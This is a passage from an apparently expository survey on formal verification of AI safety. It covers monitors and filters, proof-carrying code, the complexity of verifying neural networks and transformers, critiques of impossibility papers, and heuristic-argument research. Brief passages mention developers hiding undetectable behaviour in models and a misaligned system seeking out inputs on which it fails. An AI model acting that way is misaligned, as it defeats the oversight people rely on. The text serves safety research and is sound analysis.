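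Designers can enforce rules about single actions without finding out whether a program is safe. Take any program M and pass its commands through a monitor that blocks any command to open the valve. The combined program is safe whatever M does, and proving this requires analyzing only the monitor. If M was already safe, the monitor never blocks anything and the combined program does what M did. So every safe program has a provably safe equivalent that performs one extra check per command.

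The monitor works because it can detect commands to the valve. It has no such test for "do nothing that will lead to a death", because it would have to predict the consequences of each action. The designers could give it a cautious test that also blocks some harmless actions, but they would have to state which actions are risky. For a rule like this, writing a usable specification is a bigger obstacle than the undecidability of arbitrary programs.

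Designers may be able to prove some things about a machine more intelligent than they are, even if they can't predict its decisions. In the discussion below *Nonsentient Optimizers*, an essay by Yudkowsky, one commenter argued that if an AI doesn't yet know which option it will choose, its designers can't know that it won't turn the universe into paperclips. Another replied that people can prove from a chess program's source code that all its moves will be legal, even if nobody can predict the moves. The program can list the legal moves and then choose one, so the proof only has to cover the list. Proving that the program never loses is much harder, because the proof would also have to cover the choice.

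Yudkowsky made a similar reply about programs that can change themselves. Some people had told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its source code and remove any constraint. Around 2006 he answered that the ability to change one's goals doesn't provide a motive to do so. For example, he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. As with Rice's theorem, the existence of bad programs doesn't show that designers must build one. Designers still have to find a system whose decisions depend on its present goals.

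### Cautious checkers and proofs supplied with the code

Programmers already rely on checkers that are sound but incomplete. The type checker in a typical compiler rejects any program that might add a number to a word, including some programs that would never do it. A cautious checker for the plant could approve a program only if every command to the valve passes through the interlock. It would reject a program containing the line "if 1 = 2, open the valve", although that program is safe.

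Rice's theorem implies that any checker that always finishes and never approves an unsafe program will reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could add a list of the exceptions and obtain a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. But a programmer whose safe program is rejected because of one odd line can delete that line. The checker's caution becomes a serious problem only if it rejects every design that can do the job.

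Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, lets a checker accept more designs by asking the programmer for help. Suppose the plant wants to run code from an outside supplier:

1. The plant publishes its safety policy in a formal language.
2. The supplier writes the code and marks each loop with an invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop repeats, such as "the valve is shut".
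3. A fixed procedure turns the code, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy.
4. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
5. The plant computes the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof line by line.

The plant has to trust the policy and its own proof checker, which can be small enough for people to inspect by hand, but it doesn't have to trust the supplier. If somebody changes the code on the way, the formula changes too, and the plant accepts the new code only if the proof still shows that it is safe.

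The hard part for the supplier is finding the invariants and the proof. A programmer who wrote the code for a purpose usually has a rough argument that it works, and can turn that argument into a proof with enough work. The work was considerable for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose developers reported in 2009 a proof of about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code.

The reply to the impossibility arguments is weaker for modern AI, because it depends on developers choosing a program they understand. Engineers write the training procedure for a neural network, but an optimisation process sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Usually nobody has an argument for why those numbers produce safe behaviour, so there is nothing to turn into a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a particular network is safe, but developers of large networks have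 mostly given up choosing programs they understand in order to get more capable systems.

### Architectures that always halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes we already have a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The paper shows, by reduction from the halting problem, that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies the judge. It recommends an architecture that starts from a finite set of components with proven properties and combines them only by operations that preserve those properties.

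One such property is halting. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a tester can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Melo and colleagues also suggest dividing the inputs into regions in which the network is linear and checking each region, though a large network can have a vast number of them.

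The paper's less demanding method is a filter, which works like the monitor on the valve. The system runs the network, applies the judge and replaces any rejected output with a safe default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, provided that the judge always halts and an acceptable default exists for every input. The paper acknowledges that the difficulty then lies in the judge.

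A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent that calls the model in a loop can still run forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach in two weeks, and about 2⁵ final states, few enough for human specialists to examine one by one. They also consider a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward the agent could earn. The penalty is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the agent responds to it.

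The paper goes too far when it claims that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. The odd adder described above is a counterexample. It halts after a limited number of steps for every a and b, but deciding whether it always adds correctly would require deciding whether T ever halts. Because a can be arbitrarily large, there are infinitely many inputs to check. Making these properties decidable requires a limit on input length as well as running time.

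A system can also be safe without halting. The plant's controller should run for as long as the plant does. To prove that it never opens the valve, an engineer can show that the valve starts shut and that no step of the program opens it.

### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, and the halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (Powell, 2009), a post to a mailing list on advanced AI, summarised a published proof of this. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without outside input, it must repeat a state. A deterministic machine does the same thing each time it leaves a given state, so it will repeat itself for ever.

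In principle, then, a checker can run any such machine for 2ᵐ steps and see whether the valve opens. The checker needs only about twice the machine's memory, half to simulate the machine and half to count its steps. This contradicts Melo and colleagues' objection that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it. The obstacle is time, because a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 8,000 bits and therefore about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states, and the checker may have to simulate that many steps.

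A trained network with a bounded context is finite in the same way. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, because someone could in principle run the model on every input and check each output. Faster methods have to use the network's structure, and even simple questions about networks are NP-hard.

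An agent with unlimited external memory can work like a Turing machine, even if its network is fixed. At each step, the network can read a symbol from the memory, write another and move to a neighbouring position. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program stored in its memory, can be built with fewer than 30 rules, and a small network can reproduce them. No procedure can decide, for every possible starting content of such an agent's memory, whether the agent ever takes a forbidden action. The question becomes decidable with a real disk, which is finite, but a one-terabyte disk has 8 × 10¹² bits and so has far too many possible states to search exhaustively.

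A question can also be undecidable when it covers finite machines of every size at once. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem about finite structures to argue this for "all finite hardware configurations" in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. A particular machine has one configuration, so this doesn't make its safety undecidable.

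A natural compromise is to ask only whether a program opens the valve within T steps. A checker can answer by running the program for T steps, so the question is decidable however much memory the program uses. How long this takes relative to the length of the question depends on how T is written. In binary, a 300-digit number can be as large as about 2³⁰⁰, so a question that fits on one page can require a simulation that takes far longer than the age of the universe.

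No polynomial-time checker can tell, for every program, whether it opens the valve within T steps. This holds whether or not P equals NP, because the question is EXP-complete and P is known to be smaller than EXP. EXP is the class of questions answerable in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input length n. To see why the valve question is EXP-complete, take any question in EXP and a program that answers it within, say, 2^(n²) steps. Change the program so that it opens the valve if the answer is "yes" and does nothing if the answer is "no". Asking whether the changed program opens the valve within that many steps, plus a few for the change, then answers the original question. We can write the new question down quickly because 2^(n²) has only n² + 1 binary digits. Like Rice's theorem, this result limits methods that must work for every program. We can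 still use an invariant to prove in a few lines that a particular program never opens the valve.

### Incompleteness and the verifier that may abstain

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. For safety, this follows from the argument with W. Suppose a sound theory could prove the safety of every safe program. We could then run any program while searching through all the theory's proofs. Eventually either the valve would open or a proof of safety would turn up, so we could always tell whether the program was safe, which is impossible. Every sound theory therefore leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety.

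Hasan (2026) claims a new reason for this incompleteness in a single-author preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Hasan represents one interaction with an AI as a string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan proves that for each sound theory and all large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity.

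The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A proof of "P(x) and K(x) > n" includes a proof that K(x) > n, and Chaitin had already shown that theories can't prove this for large n. The argument doesn't depend on compliance. It also shows that "x has an even number of bits and K(x) > n" is unprovable for large n, even though it is easy to check whether x has an even number of bits.

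To certify an interaction x, a verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose a car's policy is to stay below 30 km/h, its sensors deliver a million random bits and it drives at 25 km/h. The interaction's complexity is about a million bits, but proving compliance only requires comparing 25 with 30. More generally, if a program that always halts can check the policy, a record of its run proves compliance for every compliant x, however complex. If no such program exists, some compliant interactions may lack proofs, but Gödel's and Rice's results already imply this incompleteness. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each interaction. This design is sensible, but it also relies on a fixed proof checker, so his conclusion, if true, would limit it too. His paper therefore adds nothing to Gödel's and Chaitin's results on what a verifier can certify.

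*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan (2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, FORC), considers a verifier that may answer "don't know". Its main theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. Here, a system is accurate if every answer it does give is correct, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

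The proof constructs a program that the verifier A can't judge. The program takes as input another program P and a transcript of A's reasoning about P. If the transcript is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it halts immediately.

If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only when A has concluded that P always halts, and otherwise it stops by itself. But suppose A concluded that the program always halts, and somebody gave the program its own code with the transcript of that verdict. The program would confirm that the transcript is genuine and run itself on the same inputs, which would make it run itself again, and so on without end. The verdict would then be false, so A would not be accurate. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", even though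 people who assume that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program always halts.

Rice's theorem implies that an accurate verifier which always finishes must abstain on some programs. For each verifier A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct an explicit example of such a program, and show that people who trust A can solve it. Their argument is close to Gödel's original one, as they acknowledge. They extend it to harmful behaviour, provided that A always halts and doesn't itself behave harmfully, and to verifiers that give probabilities. Even if A's stated probability of halting may be wrong by up to 0.25, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains. In a version with a time limit, A needs nearly T steps to establish that some program doesn't halt within T steps, although people who trust A have a proof of constant length.

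The result is narrower than the words "human-level" suggest. One contrived program is enough to disqualify a system that solves every other problem, and the human proof assumes that A is accurate, which the human may never have established. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that programs which refer to their own verifier may become less far-fetched as AI systems grow more general. The plant's engineer can still reject any controller that takes transcripts of its own safety check as input, without losing any useful design.

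## Checking a trained neural network

Suppose the plant's owners replace its hand-written controller with a neural network trained on the decisions of good operators. Nobody chose the network's rules, but it has only 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, so whether it ever opens the valve is still decidable. The difficulty is again the amount of computation needed to find out.

Somebody also has to be able to write the property down. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels pictures of animals. It is correct if it labels dogs as dogs, but a picture of a dog is extremely hard to define formally, and someone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Researchers can formalise narrower properties, such as robustness (a small change to a picture doesn't change its label) and fairness (a credit decision doesn't depend on certain sensitive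 facts about the applicant). The rule about the valve is also easy to formalise.

### Why finding a bad input is NP-complete

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant and usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Verifiers check whether any permitted input produces a bad output, where linear inequalities define which inputs are permitted and which outputs are bad.

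Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange confirmed the claim after finding and repairing gaps in both halves of the proof.

The proof of hardness translates a 3-SAT formula into a network. Write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and take the clause "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃". A small piece of network computes

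1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃)).

The inner bracket counts how many of the clause's three conditions hold. If none holds, as when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the result is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one holds, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so the result is 1. The network has one such piece for each clause, and a final unit adds the results. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. If we define a total of m as the bad output, some input produces it if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

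This works for binary inputs, but a network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, each condition counts as ½, so each clause has a count of 1½ and scores 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The translation must reject such inputs, but linear inequalities on the inputs can't do this, because any set they define that contains 0 and 1 also contains ½.

Katz and colleagues added a test to each input to reject intermediate values, but their test also accepted ½. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

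ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The first two terms give the distance between x and ½, so the expression is zero only if x is 0 or 1. An output then counts as bad only if all these tests give zero and the total is m.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Inputs are real numbers, so using a bad input as the certificate requires showing that, whenever bad inputs exist, at least one has a reasonable number of digits. Katz and colleagues hadn't shown this. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are active, meaning that they pass their number on instead of replacing it with zero. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then find in polynomial time a bad input that fits the list. This also shows that a bad input with few enough digits exists whenever any bad input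 does.

Checking a network can be computationally hard even if it has only one hidden layer or very simple weights. If each input lies between 0 and 1, a single hidden layer can compute the sum of the distances |xᵢ − ½| and subtract 1 for each unsatisfied clause of a Boolean formula. With n variables, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so checking whether it can reach n/2 means checking whether the formula can be satisfied. Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

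Confirming that no bad input exists is coNP-complete, as it was for the original controller. But the networks in the proof encode logical formulas in their weights, so the theorem does not show that networks trained to run a plant are equally hard to check.

### What verifiers can prove

*Reluplex* is also the name of a verification program that Katz and colleagues built. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from its ReLU units, a network is a set of linear equations, which linear programming handles easily. Each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so a straightforward search through 300 units might have to examine 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex splits a unit into these two cases only when it has to, and often finishes without splitting most units.

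Katz and colleagues tested the program mainly on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, which read five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommend a turn. They checked rules such as "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" for every combination of inputs in a stated range. *Reluplex* reports that the program could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

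Many newer verifiers start by calculating bounds. Given a range for each input, they work out a range for each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. This is fast and never approves an unsafe network, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.1, which is always 0.1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit has to allow for the first being 0 while the second is 1, so it can prove only that the output is at least −0.9. If it splits the range of x into ten equal parts and treats each separately, the two units can differ by at most 0.1 within a part, so it can prove that the output is never negative. Leading tools combine better bounds with repeated splitting, and can decide every case if they split for long enough.

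Developers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The report on the 2024 event, by Christopher Brix and colleagues, lists eight teams and 20 groups of benchmarks, 12 regular and eight extended. The networks in these competitions have ranged from the ACAS Xu controllers to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The questions about such large classifiers are narrow, however. A typical one is whether a particular picture keeps its label when its pixels change by less than a stated amount, so a proof for one picture doesn't cover the next. Large language models can have a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16, and nobody has a formula for most of what people want from them.

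The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. When a large network is checked over a narrow range of inputs, there may be only a few ReLU units that could be either active or inactive, and the verifier can treat the rest as linear. A much smaller network checked over a wide range may have hundreds of such units. Designers can make a network easier to verify by training it so that its calculated bounds are tight, just as they could add an interlock to the plant's original controller, but this training usually makes the network somewhat less accurate.

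### Transformers and the circuits inside networks

Language models use transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type with "unique hard attention", in which each position takes information only from the single highest-scoring position. The paper proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. If "accepts" means "gives a forbidden answer", this is the problem of deciding whether any prompt makes the model misbehave.

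The proof relies on small transformers that can check very long texts. For example, a text can consist of cells numbered in binary, such as "0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c #" and so on up to 1111, where # marks the end of a cell. At each #, the transformer can attend to the previous # and check that the number has gone up by one. With N binary digits instead of four, the text has 2ᴺ cells, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

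Now let each run through all the numbers record the memory of a computer at one moment, with one cell of the text for each cell of memory. The next run records the next moment. To check that a memory cell has changed correctly, the transformer attends to the most recent cell with the same number, which holds its previous value, and to neighbouring cells. A small transformer can therefore recognise a correct record of a computation that uses exponentially many memory cells. It accepts some text if and only if the computation reaches the required result. (The published proof gets there through a puzzle about fitting tiles together, which can encode such a computation.)

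A short bad input can show that a ReLU network is unsafe, but the shortest bad input for one of these transformers may be too long for anyone to write down. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a family of transformers whose sizes are polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted texts have at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. The hardness doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that EXPSPACE is larger than PSPACE and therefore larger than P.

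The result depends on allowing texts of any length. A deployed model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, perhaps a million. A bad prompt within that limit is a certificate, so if the limit grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, the search for a bad prompt is in NP again. The search no longer takes double-exponential time, though it may still be infeasible.

The problem's complexity also depends on the details of the attention mechanism. When each position may attend only to earlier positions, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard if ties between equal scores go to the latest position. If ties go to the earliest, it falls to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of at most exponential length. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their proof needs transformers that can count to enormous numbers, and suggest looking for types that cannot. It is an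 open question whether training ever produces small transformers that can count this high. The researchers also report that, in practice, the verification tools that work for feed-forward networks still largely cannot handle transformers.

Interpretability researchers hope to make networks easier to check by finding out how they work. A common method is to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces some behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham found that many versions of this search are intractable for ordinary feed-forward networks. One version is to decide whether some circuit with at most k units gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. Many of these problems stay hard even when researchers accept approximate answers, or when certain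 features of the network or circuit are small.

Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means showing that it works on all of them. This matters for safety because a circuit that explains the plant controller's behaviour on a thousand recorded days may not be the part of the network that would open the valve on a day outside that record.

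Adolfi and colleagues also found easier versions of the problem. In one, a researcher only wants a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one unit it can't do without. The researcher can list the units in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so one of the removals must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a removal among a million units in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may be far from the smallest, but it may be good enough for a researcher who wants to know which parts to study. A guarantee about all inputs would require more.

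### Do these results make alignment unverifiable?

Three recent papers apply such results to AI alignment. Their titles suggest sweeping results, so it helps to separate what the papers prove from what was already known.

*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is a position paper that proves no new theorem. It cites the NP-completeness and EXPSPACE-completeness results and the other two papers to argue that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. Großmann grants that restricted systems may still be easy to verify, but argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees because they must hold in rare and difficult cases.

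This argument conflates two kinds of worst case. A guarantee for the plant's network must cover the worst input to that network, but the hardness theorems are about the hardest network to verify, which an engineer doesn't have to choose. Großmann's conclusion is more plausible for developers who train the most capable network they can and only then try to verify it.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims "five independent mathematical proofs" that safe, highly capable AI is unattainable. The complexity proof turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The theorem is correct, but it restates a known coNP-completeness result with "safe" in place of "true".

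Yao says that the barrier also applies when people accept a small rate of error, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. One unsafe input among 2ᵐ is an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so approving a system with a tolerance below that still means establishing that it has no unsafe inputs. Yao gives one in a billion as the rate that society will demand, which is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. A verifier can then test every input, because there are at most about 540 million. From 30 bits onwards, the theorem doesn't apply to that rate. Yao instead concludes that the one-in-a-billion standard falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

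For larger systems, random testing can check such a tolerance. If a system fails on more than a billionth of its inputs, the chance that 21 billion random tests all miss the failures is less than one in a billion. Running that many tests on a large model is expensive but feasible. Yao has a better argument against relying on random testing: a capable system pursuing the wrong goal may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails. But the theorem still doesn't cover such a tolerance.

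In another theorem, Yao states that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume among all possible settings. If so, training would almost never find one. In the proof, Yao defines a safety margin for each setting, counts a setting as safe if its margin is at least ε, and notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. But then any setting with a margin above ε stays safe under every small enough change, so it is surrounded by a small ball of safe settings, which has volume. Yao instead claims that some arbitrarily small change always brings the margin below ε, which contradicts the margin's continuity. Yao's own experiment also fits the theorem badly. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold, but the expected number would have been zero if such policies took up no volume.

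Two of Yao's other results assume that safe policies are this scarce, so they are unsupported too. According to a further theorem, for any list of alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them can make safe. This is false if doing nothing is safe, because a technique that replaces every policy with one that does nothing always produces a safe policy, even though the technique is useless in practice.

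Agarwal (2026) says the ingredients of *No Certificate for Alignment* are well established and claims credit for combining them into a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to run in polynomial time) all at once. The first of the paper's two main theorems follows from the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, if P ≠ NP. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows fall under the NP-completeness result.

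The second theorem is meant to hold even if P = NP. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. The verifier must treat the two alike, so it either approves the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

This argument works only if the verifier can't look inside the system. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier has one parameter θ, outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of tests is sure to tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, since every test input may fall outside the gap between them. But a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. The paper's definition gives the verifier the system itself as input and doesn't prevent it from reading θ. If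 P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could also check linear properties of every ReLU network in polynomial time, so the claim that the second barrier would remain is wrong for such properties.

The theorem does apply to an outside auditor who can send prompts to a company's model but can't see its weights. Such an auditor can never rule out bad behaviour on untested prompts, however much computing power they have. That is a good reason for auditors to ask for access to the weights.

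Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to give outputs of at least 0.5 on a certain square. A simple bound-calculating verifier could certify only 49% of the square, and Agarwal presents this as a gap that the second theorem guarantees. But the 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear within each one. A complete verifier could check every region almost at once and either prove the property or find a bad input. The experiment shows that one quick method gives loose bounds, which is a much smaller obstacle than the theorem describes.

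Agarwal is still right that people who make a safety claim should say which inputs it covers, how often it may be wrong and what lies outside it. Großmann's strongest argument about guarantees, which also doesn't depend on complexity theory, is that a failure rate of one in a million gives about 1,000 failures in a billion uses, and that copying or interaction between systems can spread the effects of a single failure.

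Some results from cryptography concern systems deliberately made hard to check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in some models so that no efficient test can detect it. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and colleagues that, for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Does safe behaviour have a short certificate?

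The network's developer could supply a proof of safety along with the weights, but if NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no short proof. This matters in practice only if networks that people would actually train are among them.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. They wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a model reaches a certain accuracy, and applied them to 151 trained models. Running a model on every possible input gives an exact answer but a very long proof. Proofs that used an understanding of how the model works were shorter, but short proofs tended to give weaker guarantees. This is because a model's weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the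 worst case for each one, and these assumptions weaken the guarantee further at each step.

It might be better to ask for an explanation of why a network is safe than for a proof that it is. Suppose a network is safe on an enormous number of inputs, many of which a random network would fail on. Either this is an incredible coincidence or some structure in the network causes it. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) that such a structure always has a short description that a computer can check.

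His conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are circuits of simple logical operations in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

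- for every C with property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random rearrangement of strings, each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of violations is therefore about 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ.

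A version for neural networks uses the same numbers. The network takes an input of 2n values, each −1 or 1, and produces n outputs. It has the property if no input makes all n outputs negative. If its weights are random and each output is negative half the time, independently of the others, a given input makes all n negative with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20 there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Each has about a one-in-a-million chance of making every output negative, so we would expect about a million violations.

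Now suppose a network of this size has no input that makes both outputs negative. The weights leading to the second output might be exactly the negatives of those leading to the first, with no constants added. The two outputs then always add up to zero, so they can't both be negative. A hint as short as "Compare outputs 1 and 2" saves the verifier from testing a trillion inputs.

Zero violations might not be a coincidence even though the average is a million, because a random network's outputs on different inputs are correlated, and a few random networks might account for most of the violations. Random reversible circuits with enough gates avoid this problem because their outputs on different inputs are almost independent. For n = 20, the chance that such a circuit has no violations is about e^(−2²⁰), or one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

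### The case for the conjecture, and Aaronson's doubt

Counting circuits gives the conjecture some support. For n = 20, a circuit has 60 wires, and each gate is one of about 1.4 billion possible reversible operations on three of them. So there are at most about 10⁹¹⁴⁰⁰ circuits with 10,000 gates. If each had a one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of having the property, we would expect none to have it by luck. Circuits with the property do exist, but they have it because of some structure. Someone who builds one on purpose knows why it works and can usually write the reason down as advice.

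The second condition makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim that safe circuits have short proofs. V only has to reject nearly all random circuits, so it may accept some that violate the property, as long as they are rare. If V had to reject every circuit that violates the property, then every circuit without violations would have a short proof that it has none. Deciding whether a circuit has no violations is coNP-complete, so NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

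Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true. One reason for doubt is that a single algorithm would have to recognise every possible reason a circuit could have the property, including reasons that depend on undiscovered mathematics, such as a deep fact about numbers. The counting argument shows that circuits with the property don't have it by chance, but it doesn't show that what makes them special has a short description, or that a fast algorithm could distinguish that description from nonsense.

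Refuting the conjecture without further assumptions would be very hard, however, because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, every circuit with the property has a short proof of it, and nearly all random circuits lack the property, so the conjecture is true. A critic can more realistically hope to show that the conjecture conflicts with another widely believed one.

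The Alignment Research Center has since worked towards a goal that is easier to measure, which Neyman described in *Competing with Sampling* (2025). The goal is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights and an explanation of its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. Researchers can test progress on particular kinds of network without settling the conjecture.

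### Heuristic arguments

An accepted piece of advice would explain why a network fails far less often than chance would suggest, but wouldn't prove that the network never fails. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a way to use such explanations, which they call heuristic arguments. Their approach is to treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection, and then revise the estimate.

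In the example with 20 outputs, the starting estimate is about a million violations. If someone points out that the first two outputs always have the same sign, the chance that all 20 are negative doubles, so the estimate rises to about two million. If someone instead points out that the first two outputs always add up to zero, the estimate falls to zero. Mathematicians reason like this when they predict how many pairs of primes differ by two, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

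Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever else people learn, a heuristic estimate can change when someone finds a new argument. But the estimate can treat the thousands of small errors caused by irregularities in the weights as independent, so that most of them cancel out. A proof like those of Gross and colleagues has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up in the same direction.

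For the plant, we want to estimate the probability that the network opens the valve. If this happens on one input in 10¹⁵, ordinary testing will almost certainly never see it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for such cases in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers. One method searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for having searched. Another measures the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output. Both were more accurate than random sampling, and searching was more accurate than extrapolating. But searching can fail if the bad inputs are too hard to find, which matters most when somebody has hidden them. Extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure.

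Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can mislead by omission. Someone who wants a network approved can mention the connections that lower the estimated risk and leave out those that raise it. An honest developer may also miss a connection, such as several safeguards failing together on a rare combination of signals. The estimate depends on which arguments are included, and there is no general test for whether an important one is missing.

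The conjecture implies that good advice exists, but gives no method for finding these arguments. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to build the explanation during training, by updating it each time the network's weights change. The explanation might then develop over the same millions of small steps as the network's behaviour, and nobody would have to reconstruct it from the final weights.

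## Weak judges and strong provers: interactive proofs and debate

A certificate is a single message that the developer sends and the verifier checks. A verifier who can also ask the developer randomly chosen questions can check many claims that have no known short certificate.

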